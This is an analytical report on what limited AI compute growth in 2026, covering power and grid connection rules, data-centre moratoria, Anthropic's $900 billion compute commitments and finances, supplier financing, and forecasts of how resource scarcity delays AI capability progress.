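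Batteries store power but don't generate it, so they can help a site get through peaks but can't replace a grid connection. At an assumed price of $100 per kilowatt-hour before installation, enough batteries to run a one-gigawatt site would cost $400 million for four hours or $2 billion for twenty. SemiAnalysis expects American companies to install more than 20 gigawatts of batteries a year, so battery supply looks like less of a problem than the supply of large turbines.

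A site can also connect sooner by agreeing to switch off when the grid is short. PJM has proposed rules that would require such customers to cut their use within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure would bring a 120-day suspension and a second would end the service (Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026)). The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, offers a similar arrangement for up to seven years while the customer waits for a full connection. If a gigawatt of chips earns $20 billion a year, the low end of what SemiAnalysis implies for Anthropic, switching off for the equivalent of 22 hours would lose $50 million, and a 120-day suspension would lose over $6 billion.

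Old factories and cryptocurrency mines already have grid connections, so a new tenant mainly has to wait for the refit, and pays higher rent for the time saved. But the existing connection limits how many chips the site can power, and a refit can go wrong. The Information lists CoreWeave's project in Texas with Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner, among the industry's troubled sites. Labs can also rent computing capacity abroad. In November, Asian cloud companies had machines already running that American customers could use immediately. A new site in Asia, however, may be no easier to power than one in the United States. In Japan, for example, data centres account for more than half of the expected growth in electricity demand.

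A lab can spread its chips across several sites. Ostrovsky notes that the largest American power station can generate around 7 gigawatts, while training a frontier model could need 10 by the end of the decade. He expects labs to link several data centres by fibre-optic cable and train across them, which would let them use power wherever it is available but make training runs more complicated.

### What electricity costs a lab

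*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes "a severe near-term supply crunch". AI companies warn that the United States could lose its lead over China for lack of energy. Ostrovsky replies that electricity is cheap compared with chips. A company that can afford the hardware can usually afford the power, even if it has to outbid everyone else.

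The Foxconn chairman's figures for a one-gigawatt site provide a check on this. He estimates depreciation at six times the $1.3 billion electricity bill, which is equivalent to writing off the cost of building the site over six years. Electricity is then about 14% of depreciation and electricity combined. The table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest building costs among the estimates from Bernstein and Nvidia.

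| Building cost per gigawatt | Depreciation per year | Electricity's share at $1.3 billion a year | Share if electricity costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | $5.8 billion | 18% | 31% |
| $47 billion | $7.8 billion | 14% | 25% |
| $60 billion | $10 billion | 12% | 21% |

Electricity's true share of the site's yearly cost is probably lower, because the total leaves out interest, staff and maintenance. The electricity bill also works out at nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for a site at full power all year, which is a high price for a large industrial customer. Even without correcting for these, doubling the price of electricity would raise the site's yearly cost by only 14% on the middle estimate.

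PJM's auctions also show that a lab has little reason to care about the price. The payment for keeping power stations ready rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to the legal maximum of $325 for 2028/29. For a one-gigawatt site, that is an increase from about $11 million to $119 million a year, still little more than 1% of the site's yearly cost.

Delay costs much more than electricity. If a gigawatt brings in $20 billion in revenue a year, a lab that gets it six months late loses $10 billion in sales, enough to pay the electricity bill for nearly eight years. Chips already in the building lose about $650 million in value every month they wait for power. This is why labs will pay for inefficient engines and expensive temporary power.

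Ostrovsky's reply is convincing on price, but places in a grid queue don't go to the highest bidder. Money gets a turbine delivered sooner, but it does much less to speed up an engineering study or win a county council vote. The evidence therefore suggests that the binding constraint is getting power to a given site by a given date, with peak capacity adding to the problem in regions such as PJM. Yearly generation is not a binding constraint yet.

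A lack of power holds back computing only where the chips are ready. A site that has its machines but lacks a transformer would be able to do more computing as soon as it got more power. A lab still waiting for scarce memory would gain nothing from an earlier power connection. Chips and powered buildings were both scarce for most of 2026, so power limited some sites but did not determine how fast the whole industry could expand.

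### The public limits of 2026

An increase in electricity prices that barely affects a lab can matter a lot to the people who share its grid. The yearly cost of PJM's capacity auctions rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion, and New Jersey's utility board blamed capacity prices for most of a $22 to $28 increase in monthly household bills. An independent monitor attributed at most a quarter of the region's 76% rise in wholesale prices to data centres, and some observers blame PJM's forecasts instead. But by the summer of 2026 voters were angry about noise and water as well as bills, and politicians began to respond.

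Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt on 3 August to new data-centre connections to the ERCOT grid until regulators had audited the projects' owners, tax breaks, and use of power and water. ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", its first joint study of large connection requests (Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026)). The order didn't apply to sites that generate their own power without a grid connection, or to parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso (KETR's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026)). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres faced possible delays.

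On 21 September Abbott closed part of the gap by telling the state's environmental agency to also stop issuing permits for data centres, which affected projects with their own gas plants. The permit freeze ended in mid-November, and SpaceX appears to have received the first new permit, for a $24 billion project. The freeze on grid connections was to last until the audit was complete. ERCOT planned to report its findings on 10 December, and the utility commission planned to discuss them a week later (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules. A developer who gets approval in December could therefore be one of the last to get it for some time.

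The federal orders have so far changed nothing for any site. On 18 June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told six regional grid operators, including PJM but not ERCOT, to justify their rules for connecting large users or propose better ones. FERC wanted clearer studies, protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades, and options for users willing to cut their demand. The orders didn't change any operator's rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains, and they left siting and retail prices to the states.

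All six operators had filed proposals by the end of November, and FERC has not yet ruled on them. PJM wants to study new data centres and new power stations together in 12 months. It expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027 (The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*), so the first studies would finish near the end of 2028. Anyone who hadn't ordered transformers by then would still have to wait for them. FERC may not approve the plan. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut off large users that hadn't brought new generation, because the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). One of PJM's new proposals would make on-site power less attractive by limiting how much a customer can subtract from its grid use to 50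 megawatts.

Local moratoria are spreading faster than either. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). In November, Mooresville, North Carolina, stopped accepting applications for new data center projects for 12 months, joining 56 other municipalities in the state (WFAE, *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects*, 2026). Moreno Valley, California, adopted a 45-day halt on approvals on 17 November while it considers a permanent ban, and its city attorney expects the city to extend the halt (KVCR News, *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development*, 2026).

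Local bans and moratoria on data centres mostly concern zoning and building plans, sometimes water, and less often electricity, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). The article predicts that courts will strike down most permanent bans, which is why towns prefer temporary ones. A halt on applications does not cut power to data centres already running. New sites take years to build and connect, so a town that refuses applications in 2026 mainly reduces labs' choice of sites from 2028 onward. Developers can often apply in the next county instead.

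## Can the labs pay for the compute they have ordered?

Data centres take years to build and connect, so a lab has to order capacity 12 to 18 months before it knows what customers will pay for it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Much of that revenue comes from contracts that customers can reduce or end with little or no notice. *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment* (Asianet Newsable) reports that customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September. Anthropic owed its suppliers five times that amount over the following twelve months.

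### What a wrong forecast costs

Amodei told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic's compute needs had become a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid, according to The Indian Express. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic didn't buy more compute, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $10 billion and had been growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A lab that trusted this forecast could order compute costing $1 trillion a year, starting in late 2027. Amodei said that if revenue then came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would be only $250 billion at the end of 2027.

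Patel found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's other forecasts. Amodei expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within about three years, which should be worth trillions of dollars. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how fast customers would adopt it, so the revenue might follow a year or two later, or conceivably five. Patel suggested that the lab could use the system for AI research in the meantime. Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns, so spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion would help, but not enough to justify the risk of ruin. That answer is less convincing if a rival places the larger order and revenue arrives in time to pay for it, because the rival would then have over three times as much compute.

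Ordering too little is also expensive, but a company can survive it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, equal to about half its compute bill, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*). The premium isn't public, but at 50% it would have added about $1.7 billion to that quarter's bill. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the change mainly on the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

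Amodei told CNBC in November that Anthropic tries to "err on the low side and buy more on the spot market", according to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*. It did err on the low side for 2026. Growing tenfold a year from $10 billion in January, annualised revenue would have reached about $68 billion by the end of October, but it reached $81 billion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. To meet that demand with long-term contracts, Anthropic would have had to bet in 2025 on even faster growth than the tenfold trend, which Amodei considered too risky to rely on.

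A wrong forecast also changes how a lab divides its compute between customers and research. In a simplified example that Amodei gave Patel, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers and does research with the rest. If demand is lower than expected, the lab has more compute for research but may lose money. Higher demand than expected raises profits but leaves less compute for research. Anthropic's accounts only partly fit this model. Demand exceeded the company's expectations in the first half of 2026, yet serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute bill. Anthropic seems to have kept compute for research (or for its staff's own use of Claude) and let customers wait.

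### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion through 2045, according to its amended prospectus of 2 November. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months from 30 September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). About $213.8 billion of the total is under contracts that include termination rights or depend on a supplier first securing finance, buildings or permits. Only $4.3 billion of that is due in the first twelve months.

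The final prospectus raised the total to $900.9 billion and lowered the conditional part to $186.2 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). Some suppliers had probably met their conditions by then.

The press had reported several lower totals before November. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report, drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus. So did the *Wall Street Journal* report behind Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). The public filing of 26 October left the table of obligations blank (The National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026), so journalists added up the individual contracts. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives one of the lowest sums. MarketWatch's total was $807 billion, according to IBTimes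 UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD | CNA |
| October, before the public filing | Over $600 billion | A longer list that includes the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda | Asianet Newsable |
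| 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| 26 October | Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud contracts, plus leased chips | Kahn |
| Late October | About $800 billion | Sums of individual deals, including spending that may never happen | Tom's Hardware, IBTimes UK |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases | The National Law Review |

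If Anthropic's figure counts each contract in full, Nscale and Lambda account for $86 billion of the $377 billion gap between the first and last totals. About $60 billion more comes from growth in the contracts with SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google and Microsoft between the September draft and the November filing. The remaining $231 billion presumably comes from suppliers missing from Reuters' list, such as Fluidstack, which has a $50 billion deal. The November total leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements without a fixed price.

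Most of the September total was take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference, and its contract with Amazon works similarly. A lab that commits to spending $10 billion a year but needs only $6 billion of computing still owes $10 billion, so each chip-hour it uses costs two-thirds more. Anthropic can leave the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults.

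The SpaceX contracts are much easier to leave. At full delivery they cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Either company could end them with 90 days' notice, one contract by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors, a financial newsletter, expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX before any other supplier. But Anthropic expects to pay for nearly all of its conditional capacity only after September 2027, so if SpaceX left in the spring, the replacement machines might not be ready.

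### Comparing the bills with the money

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. That is $2 billion less than its commitments for the following twelve months, before staff and other costs. But it doesn't have to cover these costs from revenue alone.

Anthropic's November share sale raised $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion that went to the founders for their own shares. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. The company expected to receive about $104.8 billion from both sales after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The September cash and credit figures below come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026).

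| Anthropic's position | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Commitments due from October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 |
| Third-quarter revenue, times four | 67.8 |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end of September | 131.9 |
| Net proceeds of the November share sales | 104.8 |
| Bank credit line | 14.8 |

Anthropic's cash and the money from its new shares total $236.7 billion, enough to pay the first year's commitments more than three times over even with no revenue. The company's reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is a poor guide to its ability to pay. About $94.3 billion of that loss was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares rose in value along with the company.

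Banks and the investment firm Blackstone also agreed in October to lend $63 billion for chips that Anthropic will use. The money goes to a separate company that buys the chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, so it isn't included in the table. Anthropic avoids paying for the hardware up front but repays the cost through its rent.

Anthropic could also borrow up to $77 billion by issuing convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google, according to 董 (2026), in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”*. Broadcom's share is up to $42 billion and can cover lease payments. Those notes normally carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic doesn't meet certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The loans would therefore cost more when Anthropic needed them most.

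After the first year, Anthropic's compute bills rise to an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone would average $103 billion a year once delivered. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing and its other cash costs stayed at about $23 billion a year, roughly the third-quarter rate, it would have $45 billion a year left for compute. It would use up about $25 billion of its cash in the first year and $71 billion in each year after that, so its money would last until about autumn 2030. This estimate leaves out interest, taxes and further compute purchases. Nervous lenders would also cause trouble well before the cash ran out, but Anthropic could still survive a few bad quarters.

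Anthropic would need about $139 billion a year to pay these bills entirely from revenue, roughly twice its annualised third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. The investor Michael Burry, a well-known sceptic about AI companies, says that revenue must grow by at least 11.6% a month through 2027 for Anthropic to meet its commitments. That would multiply revenue by five over the fifteen months from October 2026. Anthropic's growth in the third quarter was equivalent to nearly 14% a month, but few companies of its size have ever sustained that pace, and its quarterly growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

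The finance professor Aswath Damodaran has projected that Anthropic's revenue in 2036 could be between $200 billion and $1.5 trillion. Even $200 billion would be well above the average yearly compute bill for the late 2020s, but it might come too late, because Anthropic's existing commitments are heaviest before 2031 and average about $30 billion a year after that.

### OpenAI and the companies with other businesses

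OpenAI's finances are harder to check because it hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders can't compare its cash with its bills as they can for Anthropic. OpenAI has filed confidentially to sell shares, but Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that it doesn't intend to list before 2027. Press reports put its compute plan at $856 billion, but a plan can include spending that no contract yet requires.

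Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs perhaps $10–15 billion a year, so the 12 gigawatts that Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects OpenAI to have by 2030 would cost roughly $120–180 billion a year. OpenAI expects SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to share the building costs of Stargate, its $500 billion infrastructure project. Amodei also said that some rivals "have not written down the spreadsheet" and that business customers are less fickle than consumers. But he was describing competitors, and a lab can order too much compute whatever its source of revenue.

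Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can pay for data centres largely from the profits of their older businesses and by selling bonds. Their advantage over Anthropic is steady income and long credit histories, not necessarily more cash. At the end of June, Anthropic had larger cash reserves than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). If demand for AI disappoints, Google can use some of the spare machines for search or cloud customers and will still have income from advertising, while Anthropic has no comparable second business.

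Bond investors care about this difference. Several fund managers expect the main rating agencies to rate Anthropic in the BB category, below investment grade, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. A BB rating would exclude Anthropic from the $8.6 trillion market for high-grade American corporate bonds and limit it to a riskier market of about $1.7 trillion, where borrowers pay higher interest. KBRA, a smaller agency, already rates it BB+, one notch below investment grade. Junior debt from deals that finance Anthropic's capacity has traded at yields above 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026).

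### Suppliers that have to borrow first

A signed contract with a neocloud, a smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips, doesn't guarantee that the chips will arrive. The neocloud typically borrows against the rent it expects from the contract, and only then pays for chips and a building. If lenders refuse or ask for too much interest, the lab doesn't get its capacity, even if it has plenty of cash.

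Anthropic's amended prospectus warns that suppliers may fail to deliver the compute it has ordered. Nscale, which is due to supply up to $44.6 billion of capacity, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing. About $34.9 billion of the $41.3 billion Lambda deal ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building. In late October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue, and he predicted mass failures among neoclouds. He has a stake in this, because SpaceX competes with neoclouds for tenants, but lenders' doubts about them are well documented.

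Chipmakers have acted to reassure lenders. In the $63 billion deal, Broadcom promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying its rent. If the outstanding debt were $40 billion and the used chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the lenders' recovery to 72.5% of the debt, or $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion. The chips are Google's TPUs, which KBRA considers harder to rent to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them.

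Suppliers also invest directly in their customer. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm bought smaller amounts. In August, AMD had raised $4.75 billion in its largest ever bond sale, a few weeks after promising to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which uses its chips (Stanciuc (2026), in *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*).

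These arrangements let Anthropic obtain chips that it might not be able to finance as cheaply alone. They also mean that bad news about one lab could hurt several suppliers at once. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, argues that the guarantees protect individual lenders but concentrate risk in the wider financial system. If Anthropic's sales fell, Broadcom could face claims on its guarantees while its shares in Anthropic were losing value. Broadcom would then be less able to support the next loan, which could disrupt other labs' orders.

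### Does money limit the labs now?

Anthropic isn't short of money now. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out. In November, investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as it offered. More cash would let it pay higher spot prices, but it wouldn't get power transformers or memory stacks built any sooner. Money probably already limits the neoclouds, and labs may notice the effects in 2028, when capacity that depends on today's loans should open.

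Finance contributed to the compute shortage of 2026, because Anthropic feared bankruptcy and ordered less than its customers turned out to want. The same caution will limit how much compute it can run in 2028. The company has enough money to pay for larger orders today, but it can't know whether later demand will cover their cost.

If revenue growth slowed for long, a lack of capital would limit how much compute the labs could buy. Anthropic's shares fell below their sale price within a week of listing, which makes another large share sale less attractive, and borrowing would cost it more if its revenue disappointed. But weak demand would also relieve the shortage of compute for a while. Anthropic can't cancel its contracts for machines ordered in 2026, so they would keep arriving, as they would during a pause, and there would be fewer customers to use them. Anthropic would then have more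 compute for research than it had planned, but less money to order the next generation of machines.

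## How much do resource limits slow AI progress?

Shortages of memory, power connections and finance have made compute more expensive and often delayed it, but the world's total has kept growing fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. If a lab's own supply grows at that rate and it can get only half the compute it wants today, it will have that amount in about seven months.

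Jensen Huang's estimate that Nvidia's supply chain could meet 70% of demand implies a shorter delay, since a lab that received 70% of the chips it wanted would run about three and a half months behind its plans. Its research could fall less far behind, because the lab can make customers bear most of the shortage, as Anthropic seems to have done. Shortages would delay AI by years only if compute grew more slowly for a long time.

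### Bigger projects take longer

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that a slowdown is likely. Nobody knows what a thousand times more compute would earn, so investors prefer to expand about tenfold at a time and check the returns before paying for the next step. Each step also has a longer lead time than the last, which Epoch AI defines as the time from planning a project to deploying the model it produces.

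| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

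Investment rises ten-thousandfold from the top of the table to the bottom, and lead times grow by four or five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment.

Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which it estimated had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. OpenAI's yearly spending on compute had risen from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, or about 2.2 times. At that rate, the time needed to reach a trillion dollars is:

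*t = ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years*

Counting from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar OpenAI cluster from late 2030 to around 2035.

That delay is hard to reproduce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so one extra year per step would move the date only to late 2032. Epoch AI says the delays accumulate, but gives no formula. If the first step took one year longer than the trend and the second took two years longer, the cluster would arrive in mid-2033. Epoch AI also uses eight months per step instead of a year when discussing uncertainties, and considers four months plausible.

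The starting figure may also be too low. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the lowest of the recent estimates, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost about $67 billion to build. If that cost grew 2.2 times a year, it would reach a trillion dollars in mid-2029, and there would be only 1.2 tenfold steps to delay between the two amounts.

The labs have also been less patient than Epoch AI's argument assumes. Anthropic has committed to years of purchases without waiting to see what each expansion earns. Lead times can also shrink, as xAI showed by finishing Colossus 1 quickly. But nobody has built a chip factory that fast, and the later expansions need new factories. Epoch AI's claim that resource limits slow progress is convincing, but a delay of one to three years is easier to defend than a delay of five.

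### Why training runs can grow faster than the stock

Slower growth in a lab's total compute wouldn't immediately slow the growth of its largest training runs. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold each year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their machines.

Suppose a lab's total compute grows 3.3-fold each year and its largest training run uses 10% of the year's compute. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, it will use 15% of the total after one year and 23% after two. The extra share has to come from compute that would otherwise serve customers or run experiments, so the lab can't keep increasing it for long.

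Labs have also made training runs bigger by making them longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the compute used in frontier training runs grew 4.8-fold a year, while the compute that the clusters could supply in a fixed period grew only 3.2-fold. Longer runs supplied the remaining factor of 1.5. If both trends continued, a frontier run would last a full year by about March 2029, with a 90% confidence interval from February 2028 to November 2030. A lab unwilling to train for more than a year would then be limited to the slower growth rate.

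### How earlier forecasts have held up

Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, which follows a 2024 study of the same question, projects that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will keep growing exponentially to 2030. It describes the most credible reason for a break in this trend as a change in how society coordinates AI development, such as a change in investor sentiment. The projection is hard to reconcile with the same organisation's lead-time argument, unless "growth" includes slower growth.

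The physical limits have so far raised prices and delayed sites but have not stopped that growth, which some forecasters underestimated. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in 2025, assumed that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through 2027, well below the current estimate of 3.3. It expected the leading company's compute to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, increasing its share of the total.

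*Slowdown After 2028* is far more pessimistic about the following years. It argues that unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029, training compute will grow three to four times more slowly because nobody will be able to pay for the current pace. Progress that took about six years at the recent pace would then take 20 to 25 years. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in 2026 makes commercial failure less likely, but the next few steps in scaling will cost hundreds of billions of dollars more.

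### What slower compute growth would do to capabilities

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measure capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, which introduced the measure, started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 model and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, reaching a horizon of one month takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. The paper predicted that limits on compute would slow this trend "somewhat", but that more investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown.

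Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect a much larger effect. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Less compute therefore slows progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer discoveries. In the long run, this gives a simple rule:

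*growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute for research and training*

The constant c comes from OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If compute growth halves, time horizon growth also halves, so a doubling that took seven months takes fourteen.

One test of part of the rule used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On a logarithmic scale, a single straight-line slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups of results, and about 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between size and data. With the algorithms unchanged, ten times as much training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, and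 the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030 and assumes that chips keep improving at their past rate. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about the old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and models that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

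Accounting for the growth of research staff barely changes the result, since halving compute growth still slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. The assumed shape of the curve matters much more. For week-long tasks at 50% reliability, the delay is about two years if the straight line continues, but seven years if the levelling-off in the test is real.

The inputs to this forecast are already out of date. Its spending projections come from a September 2025 article about a "$350 billion computing cost problem", and press reports now put OpenAI's compute plan at $856 billion. The two totals may not cover the same years, but with higher planned spending the slowdown could start later than 2028. Time horizons have also grown faster since 2024, which a rule based on compute growth can explain only if compute growth sped up too.

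*AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. It argues that labs, which began rapidly expanding reinforcement learning in 2024, can't continue at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute. The model's December 2025 version moved the date for a "superhuman coder" from January 2027 to December 2031 with median settings. About one year of that delay came from slower projected growth in the leading lab's compute and staff, and about one more from treating compute for experiments as a separate input.

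These two years measure how much the forecasters changed their minds, so they aren't a direct estimate of the delay that scarcity causes. But they suggest a smaller effect than Whitfill and colleagues find, partly because AI Futures Project expects AI to help with the research before compute growth slows much. The history of such models is another reason for caution about long delays. AI Futures Project notes that Tom Davidson's earlier model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040, but gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s once updated, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had expected.

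The philosopher Toby Ord also expects a slowdown, but he attributes this to each gain in capability needing exponentially more compute, rather than to a shortage of chips. He predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). He thought the compute used for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If Ord is right, ending the shortage would help the labs less than they expect, because more chips would produce smaller improvements than extra chips did in the past.

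*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would continue even if spending on AI stopped rising as a share of the economy. Better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of compute by about three each year, and better hardware contributes another factor of 1.4. Together they give a factor of 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. This holds only if algorithms keep improving at the same speed when labs have less new compute to test them on.

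### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

AI systems now do part of the labs' research, so a lab could gain the equivalent of many more researchers without gaining any chips for experiments. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)*

Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or artificial. The number a sets the weight on compute, and the elasticity σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing better ones. When σ is below 1, they eventually have more ideas than they can test.

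Let a = 0.5, and suppose compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1. Labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
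| 0.89 | 2.9 | 7.3 | About 325 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

Any value of σ below 1 limits how much a lab can increase its research output by adding researchers, but the limit may be too high to matter for many years. At σ = 0.5, adding researchers could never more than double output. At σ = 0.89, it could multiply output several times before the limit had much effect.

Under the same formula, automation changes how much output a lab gains from more compute. At σ = 0.5, doubling compute raises output by 33% before the increase in labour and by 83% after it. At σ = 2, the gain falls from 46% to 21%. Automated research could therefore make a lab's shortage of compute much worse or partly relieve it, depending on σ.

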